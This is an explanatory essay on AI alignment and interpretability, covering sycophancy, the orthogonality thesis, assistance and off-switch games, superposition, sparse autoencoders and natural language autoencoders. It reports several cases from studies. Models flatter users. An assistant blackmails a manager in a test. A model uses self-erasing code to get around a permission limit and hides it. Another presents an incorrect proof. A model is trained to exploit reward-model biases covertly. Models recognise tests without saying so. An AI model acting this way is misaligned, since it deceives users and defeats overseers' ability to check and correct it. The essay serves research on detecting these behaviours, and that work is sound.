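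Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants who talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better. The study shows that people's ratings would reward sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that ratings caused it in these 11 models.

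A model can be sycophantic with hardly any understanding of the user. The tenant's question already suggests which answer the tenant hopes for, and a model that simply agrees will usually give it. Depending on what training rewarded, a better understanding of the user could help the model notice that the tenant would rather stay on good terms with the flatmate than hear praise, or it could make the model's flattery more convincing.

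### The genie that understands

A system intelligent enough to know what people really want might still not avoid this problem by itself. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, which are the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can both correctly understand that a tenant wants to get in, but the locksmith helps while the burglar waits for the tenant to give up and leave, because they have different goals.

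The thesis is about which combinations are possible, with what Bostrom calls "some caveats", and not about which ones training tends to produce. Someone could accept it and still expect a system that learns from human writing and ratings to end up with fairly human goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows why a mismatch might be dangerous. In it, a machine brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from its centre. The machine can fulfil this by throwing her out of the building. Adding a button for the user to press if they regret the outcome doesn't help, because the machine can make a burning beam fall on the user before they press it.

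A really intelligent machine could know that the user wanted the mother alive and still not act on that knowledge, for a reason given in Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). The programmers have to give the machine its first goals before it is intelligent enough to understand what they meant. By the time it understands, it is already pursuing the goals they actually gave it. It may see that the programmers made a mistake, but correcting the mistake would not serve those goals. A participant in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* described the same situation with a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which plans to put everyone on a drug. It would listen to their protests and understand them, but they would not change what it did.

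Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, drew a comparison with evolution. People have learned that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to offspring, but this has not made them disapprove of contraception. They understand the process that produced their desires but have not adopted its "purpose" as their own.

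Nobody writes a final goal into a language model, so Bensinger's scenario doesn't apply to one directly. Training shapes a model's knowledge and its behaviour together. But sycophancy suggests that a model's behaviour can still fail to reflect what it knows. For example, a model could know that the tenant was wrong to kick in the door but have learned to say otherwise.

### Has GPT-4 weakened the warning?

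Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He did not accuse them of having believed that AI would never understand human values. His argument depends on distinguishing three achievements:

- understanding human values, which a system can do without revealing what it knows
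- specifying human values, which means having a function that people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is
- caring about human values, which means acting to promote them

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. He cites, among other evidence, a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares had also called the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The broom floods the room because it was told only to fill a cauldron.

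GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and that its answers would be roughly as reliable as an ordinary person's. That would largely solve the problem of specifying values, though not the problem of making a system care about them.

According to Barnett's summary, MIRI replied that the main difficulty had always been getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's good answers show it can state those values but there is no reason to think it cares about them. Barnett agrees about GPT-4 but thinks the reply misdescribes the original worry. Judging by the quotations he collected, he seems to be right that the worry was partly about specifying human values.

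Another reply is that answers good enough for conversation may not be good enough to optimise. Suppose a model badly overrates one plan in 10,000. Someone who asks it about a single plan will almost never notice. But a system that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 overrated ones, and if these score above the good plans, it will choose one of them. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's story was about ordinary human judgements. That is a fair reading of the story, but the problem with searching remains, because people rarely have to judge a plan that a machine has picked from a million for scoring highest on their own judgement, errors included.

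Treating a model's answers as a record of human values is also a problem if developers trained those answers on human approval. Barnett's distinction between specifying human values and merely understanding them relies on the answers being accessible and honest, and he notes that a system that merely understands might lie. A sycophantic model could distort the record without deliberately lying. When asked whether it is acceptable to kick in a door, it might give the tenant and the flatmate different answers, and it would then be unclear which answer to treat as the specification of human values.

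These objections do not refute Barnett's more limited claim. Programmers no longer need to write down everything that matters about rescuing somebody's mother, because a language model can fill in most of it. This does not settle what the model will do with that knowledge.

### Making people's wants the goal

Some researchers have tried to design the connection between knowing and caring. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues describe what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same situation and receive the same reward:

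R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ)

Here s is the situation, the two a's are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ is what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine can do well only by finding out what the person wants and helping with it. It doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own, so if the person wants tea, the machine tries to get tea for the person rather than for itself.

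*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, shows why such a machine would let people stop it. Suppose that the machine could order a locksmith for the tenant. There is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the tenant, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because the flatmate is already on the way home. The machine can order the locksmith, do nothing, or propose the order and let the tenant decide:

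- order at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- do nothing: 0
- let the tenant decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If U is the value of the action to the person, and the person judges it correctly, letting the person decide is never worse than the machine's other options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The advantage of asking comes from the machine's uncertainty, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the tenant gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of asking is 6 − 10e. When e is above 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of ordering the locksmith without asking, so the machine would do better not to ask.

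An assistance game also removes one reason for sycophancy. A model trained to get high ratings is rewarded for flattery that earns them. In an assistance game, the tenant's approval is only evidence about θ, so the machine gains nothing by making that evidence misleading.

But the machine still has to interpret the evidence, which requires assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wants. It can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. If they are wrong, the machine may become confident about the wrong θ and serve people badly, even though serving them is its aim. MIRI's researchers raised a related objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers to people because it expects to learn something from them. Once it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it, it has no reason to let them stop it, even if they can see that it has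 misunderstood.

### An assistant that resorted to blackmail

Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, and models do sometimes exceed the role people have given them. For example, in Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 whose job was to handle a company's email sometimes blackmailed a manager.

The blackmail rate measures only what the model did, not whether it understood the threat to be outside its authority, so it isn't enough to show a real case of a genie that knows but doesn't care. The effect of the "desperate" vector doesn't settle this either. Blackmail would increase if desperation led the model to ignore a limit it recognised, but also if strengthening the vector made the model less likely to consider the limit at all. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find where the model represents what it is allowed to do, and check whether that representation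 was active in the runs that ended in blackmail.

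## Why can the builders of a model not say how it works?

Anthropic built the model that blackmailed the manager, but its researchers still have to search for the place where the model represents what it is allowed to do. They can't look up the lines of code responsible for the threat, as a programmer could with an ordinary email program, because a language model has no such lines.

### What the builders have and what they lack

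The builders of a language model choose its architecture and training procedure, and they can look up every weight and print every multiplication and addition behind an answer. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code that builds and trains an image-recognition network fills only a few computer screens, and that students learn to understand it. But Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and operations.

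The builders can't describe the model's learned computation in a way that a person can follow and use to predict what the model will do in new cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, under which someone understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

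Engineers have met this standard for other programs. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant because they put each one there for a purpose, whereas nobody chose a purpose for any individual weight in a language model.

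### "It's only arithmetic"

Some people object that a language model is just a long calculation, and that we fully understand it because we know every step.

Nothing is hidden, and the objection is correct on that point. Anyone with the weights and the text of the tenant's question could work out the probability of every possible next token by hand. At one arithmetic step per second, the calculation for a single token from a model with 70 billion weights would take more than 4,000 years, but the result would be correct. The same access also makes probes and steering possible.

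However, the calculation covers only one input at a time. After finding that the model helps the tenant, we would have to repeat the calculation to learn whether it helps a tenant who writes in capitals. The steps are also at the wrong level of detail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to explaining a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how the differential works wants to hear about the gears, even though quantum physics covers everything it does.

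A large network may have no mechanism that anyone could describe briefly. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. They expect a system with a broad range of human abilities to be even harder to summarise than one that plays Go, because most of what it has learned comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons can be made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle would replace such facts.

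This is a good reason to expect a complete account of a language model to be extremely long, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining a particular behaviour, because an explanation of why the model refused the tenant doesn't need to cover balloons.

### A clock with 113 hours

The best-known nearly complete account of how a network works concerns a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. People add hours on a clock the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

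The network has one layer and roughly 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

By studying the weights and activations, the researchers found that it had learned the following method:

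1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the positions of a and b to get the position of their sum, using rules from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

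3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It does this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores.

The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

It needs several circles because, on a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50, the circle with k = 14 gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1 and a wrong answer, 45, a score of 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4.

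Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The activations rose and fell in the regular waves that the method requires. Just before the output, they contained the cosines and sines of a + b, as step 2 predicts. These accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the directions that the output uses.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the network. The researchers replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy stayed the same. Its predictions got clearly worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and slightly better when they removed everything else. These results would be unlikely if the account were wrong.

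The account also helped explain why the network improved suddenly. The trigonometric method had developed gradually while the network was still getting most new pairs wrong, and the improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. But the researchers couldn't have used this to predict when the network would improve. The training also produced a general method, which counts against a stronger version of the arithmetic objection, the claim that such simple training can only produce memorised patterns. Keller and Eisenmann reject that argument for language models.

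### How complete was the account?

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Almost two years after the original study, they explained this step for a similar network. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and the total area of the rectangles approximates the area under a curve, which gives the required cosine. This explanation let them calculate a limit on the layer's error without trying every input.

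That network used a different method, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had discovered in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The network places both numbers on a circle, finds the midpoint between them, and works out the answer from the "pizza slice" that contains it. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights can determine whether it learns this method or the clock method from the same data. Both give correct sums, so someone who saw only the answers might never notice the difference.

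The clock method may be fairly common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But researchers sometimes disagree about how even small networks work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed an explanation for a wider class of operations, and Sharkey and colleagues list it among cases where different approaches led to different explanations of the same phenomenon.

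### Why a language model is harder

The addition network did only one task, and the researchers could check every possible input. A model with 70 billion weights is about 300,000 times larger. Nobody can list everything a user might type, and no formula gives the right reply to a tenant at a locked door. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models seem to require automated methods.

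Researchers also have to recognise a model's method, which is difficult if people would solve the problem differently. A model might use trigonometry to add 100 and 50, which few people would do. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher looking for fins in the activations could miss the role of the fingers.

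The opposite mistake is to see a meaning that isn't there. Researchers often interpret a direction in the activations by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. This method can produce plausible explanations even for directions that researchers pick arbitrarily.

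### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to understand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason, which is that a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to record whether a message mentions a landlord, is in French or contains a recipe. Three directions can't all be at right angles on a flat surface, so the network spaces them 120 degrees apart:

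- landlord: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, the layer stores the sum of their directions. To read a feature, the network multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. Each pair of directions overlaps by cos 120°, or −0.5, so features affect each other's readings:

| What the message contains | Landlord | French | Recipe | After replacing negatives with 0 |
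|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Landlord and French | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Many networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here, that step allows a feature to be recovered perfectly when it is the only one present. With two features present, each comes out at half its correct value. With all three, the directions cancel out, and the layer stores the same numbers as for a message with none of them.

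This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of messages, about 99% of the messages that contain any of them contain only one. If each occurs in half of all messages, the figure is only 43%. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when the features were common, but all five when they were rare.

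Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first stored number rises when the message mentions a landlord and falls when the message is in French or contains a recipe, so it has no single meaning. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests thinking of a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron stands for a single concept. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover those concepts. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how many of their findings from tiny networks apply to real ones.

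### Spread-out computations and backup routes

Larger parts of a network aren't necessarily easier to interpret than neurons. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like neurons, can respond to unrelated things, and that some information seems to be spread over several heads or layers. A researcher who examines one part at a time may therefore find only fragments of a computation.

Removing a part to see what it does can also mislead researchers, because another part may then do the same job. If a model can detect a burglar either from the wording of the question or from details about the house, researchers have to remove both routes together to see that either matters. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test, or about 166 million groups of three if there are three such routes.

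Even tiny networks can divide a job among partial copies. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because the point halfway between them is always the centre. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the circles compensate for one another's errors. No circle does the whole job alone, so none is a complete backup, but they show how the effect of removing one part can depend on which others remain.

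The researchers also found extra circles that were clearly visible in how the network represented numbers but contributed little to its answers, another case of information that is present but hardly used.

### What counts as a feature?

Researchers often say that they want to find a model's features, but they haven't agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions:

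- A feature could be any function of the input. But then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat".
- It could be any property that people understand. But a network that predicts the shapes of proteins might use a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed yet.
- It could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This is the definition they prefer, though they admit that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can check what a network that doesn't exist would do.

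*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the assumption that a single direction represents each feature. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that some models represent some concepts in other ways.

Without an agreed definition of a feature, researchers can't easily tell whether a list of features is complete, or whether two teams have found the same feature or two similar ones. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can still make progress, because even a confused concept can be useful. Biologists learned a great deal about genes before anyone knew what genes were made of. But a developer who wants to show that a model has no feature for deceiving users would need a much clearer idea of what to look for.

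### Are models grown?

Many people in the field say that developers grow models rather than build them. In *Behind the Curtain*, a September 2026 Axios article, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they could with traditional software. "Instead, you're sort of growing it," he says. According to Axios, every leading AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its AI is doing.

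In a 2023 briefing to the US president, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue strongly against the claim on their page, where they quote Neel Nanda, the lead author of the addition study, as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. They also report that a partner at the firm later admitted it wasn't true.

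A more serious objection is that "grown" makes developers sound more ignorant than they are. Lillicrap and Kording argue that we do understand how trained networks come about, and that this is useful because it lets people change the procedure and build other working networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also discusses describing a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, and notes that the training data can't be summarised as briefly. Developers choose that data too, so a company is still responsible for the data it used to "grow" a model.

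Zhong and colleagues wrote the code for all their addition networks, but they still had to examine the trained networks to find out which used the clock method and which used the pizza method.

The comparison can also make models seem more mysterious than they need to be. Nobody designed the clock method either, but researchers explained most of it. They could record every activation, replace any neuron's output with a formula and run the same sum again, which no biologist can do with a living plant.

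## What can researchers read from inside a large model?

An activation recorded from a large model is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Methods for making these lists readable differ mainly in how much researchers have to decide in advance. A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, while some newer methods produce descriptions in words without anyone choosing a property first.

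### Choosing what to look for

Anthropic's emotion vectors show the risk of choosing concepts in advance. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the "desperate" vector may respond to a model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left, only because people often describe such situations in the language of desperation. If so, the vector becoming active just before a model cheats would not show that something like desperation led to the cheating, and an alarm based on the vector would miss dangerous situations that people describe in other terms.

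Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. In one episode, the model tried to prove something that has no proof. The "desperate" vector rose during the attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that this pattern fits a change of situation better than an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. The argument isn't very convincing, since a person who wrongly believed they had found a proof would be satisfied too.

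A bigger problem is that the report gives no emotion-vector results for the episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic studied those episodes with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. Peiris proposes using emotion vectors and sparse autoencoders on the same episodes. If features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion vectors barely changed, monitoring emotion vectors would miss some of the behaviour that matters most for safety.

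### A dictionary of features

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the concepts. They train a small network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which the network learns at the same time. It rebuilds an activation h as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction of length 1 and each f, which can't be negative, is the strength of that feature. Training tries to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

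‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that discourages the network from using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The penalty helps to undo superposition. The layer with only two numbers, in which the directions for "landlord", "French" and "recipe" overlap, stores a French message about a landlord as (0.5, 0.87). A sparse autoencoder that has found the three directions could rebuild this from landlord and French at strength 1 each. It could also use landlord and French at strength 2 and recipe at strength 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalties are 2λ and 5λ, so training favours the first combination, which is the correct one.

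The same penalty can favour a misleading answer. If French messages are often about landlords, the autoencoder could learn a single direction, (0.5, 0.87), for the combination, with a penalty of only λ. A researcher who used the "landlord" feature to find messages about landlords would then miss the French ones.

Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. When Mythos Preview used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions, features that Anthropic associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris lists steering tests for features linked to forbidden actions but not for the concealment features, so the evidence on those is mainly that they were active.

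A dictionary can also lack the feature that researchers need. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested several tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of the reward models that score replies during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users.

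An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, and giving it a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The autoencoder revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. In earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. A developer looking for an unknown problem can't know which documents to include.

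### Tracing one feature to the next

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. To study this, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. In a simple version, they estimate the influence of feature A on feature B as

strength of A × change in B for each unit of A

If "landlord" has strength 3 and each unit raises "tenancy" by 0.4, its influence on "tenancy" is 1.2. Researchers build the graph by repeating this calculation from the prompt to the output.

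A language model can plan several words ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the model already represented "rabbit" as a candidate at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second.

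Attribution graphs can also help explain a mistake. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the model had to use a code tool to solve a simple sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem. Its answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but its own had more influence.

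The graph supports the explanation that the model had already worked out the sum and relied on its own answer. Without the graph, someone might have concluded that the model planned to deceive the user. This explanation doesn't cover why the model didn't tell the user about the conflict.

A graph covers one output for one prompt, so the graph for this sum doesn't show what the model would do with a tool that reports the weather. If the graph uses features from a sparse autoencoder, any gaps in the autoencoder's dictionary carry over to the graph. The influences are estimates based on small changes, so researchers still need to remove a feature completely to find out what happens without it.

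### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes the activation in writing. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone, so the description has to contain the information needed to do that.

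If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers measure success by comparing this error with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, h̄:

share of variance recovered = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 3, it recovers 0.7 of the variance.

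Of the two copies, the reconstructor learns directly from its errors, as most networks do, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and so writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. This recovers about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the main training raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries may bias the descriptions, because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read the text.

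The formula doesn't require the descriptions to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code, for example by storing information in the order of the sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

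### The users who seemed to be Russian

The method's most useful result so far may concern a model's incorrect representation of its user. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. That word doesn't seem to have been the cue, because the method's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

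According to the descriptions, the model had taken small, misleading cues as signs that the user was really a Russian speaker writing in a second language. The researchers found similar descriptions in conversations where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each conversation, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to, long before the reply began, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

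This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model can better predict such a response if it detects traces of the original language in the prompt. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. A guess that would have been right for the people who wrote those prompts was wrong for the model's English-speaking users.

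This is good evidence for the method because the training data is independent of the descriptions. To confirm that these examples caused the switching, the researchers would have to train the model without them and see whether the switching stopped. The evidence is also stronger because nobody had asked the verbaliser about Russian. A decoder that is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer without finding anything in the activation.

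### Editing the description

Researchers can also test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation.

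The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as the new rhyme. Some of the other lines were odd, including one that ended in a comment that the poem was meant to be slightly humorous. The activation clearly affects the rhyme, but changing it doesn't give the model a complete new plan.

Adding "mouse" to an activation may simply make a model more likely to say "mouse", but another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. The edit contained no new number, so it seems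 to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

### What the descriptions invent

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not solve the problem.

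The researchers also deleted single claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims made the reconstruction worse than removing false ones did, but the difference was too unreliable for judging any one claim. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. It's unclear how often the descriptions are wrong about whether a model really suspected something, because nobody can look that up.

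The verbaliser is itself a large language model, and nobody can fully explain how it arrives at its descriptions. It might also infer things that the original model didn't. Given an activation that contains "locked door" and "night", it might write that the user is probably a burglar, even if the model being studied had drawn no such conclusion.

This possibility also affects the audit of the model with the hidden objective. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without searching the training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do reliably. For example, an agent would ask for a recipe, notice that the model had added chocolate, and find a description that called this a known bias of reward models. But the researchers had made the verbaliser from the altered model, so the phrase could have come from what the verbaliser already knew from the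 invented documents rather than from the activation. The description is still useful to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden objective, but it may not show what the model was representing when it added the chocolate.

The choice of layer made a difference too. Autoencoders that the researchers trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

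Developers test models before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They took the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. Another language model judged the descriptions, and two of the researchers agreed with 97% of its judgements in a sample of 186.

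That agreement wouldn't be enough by itself. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, it would flag about 78% of all responses, because each response has 50 descriptions. Ordinary conversations provide a better check. Of 50 sessions in which Anthropic staff used Claude for programming, the method flagged two, and both were about designing tests.

The researchers treated 5% as roughly the noise level. The rate of awareness was above that in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never said that it suspected a test. It said so in more than 5% of responses in only one evaluation, the blackmail scenario.

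In the blackmail scenario, however, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to an open statement didn't mention a test. The method can therefore miss something the model is writing at that moment.

As expected, the measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing the situation as a test and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This makes it useful for comparing evaluations. But if it flags 20% of the responses, that doesn't mean the model is 20% confident that it is in a test.

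The computation required also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long conversation quickly becomes impractical.

### A list of unspoken words

Another method takes much less compute and gives a list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe this method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

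Suppose that a small change to an activation h in a middle layer affects the vector in the last layer. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for every pair of numbers in the two vectors. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts, and over the current and later positions in each text:

J = average of (change in h_final / change in h)

They then multiply J by the activation and apply the model's last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the lens's output. The averaging separates the words an activation tends to make the model say from those that happen to follow in one text.

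For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8", and that the swaps didn't work simply because the direction for "spider" contained a bit of "8".

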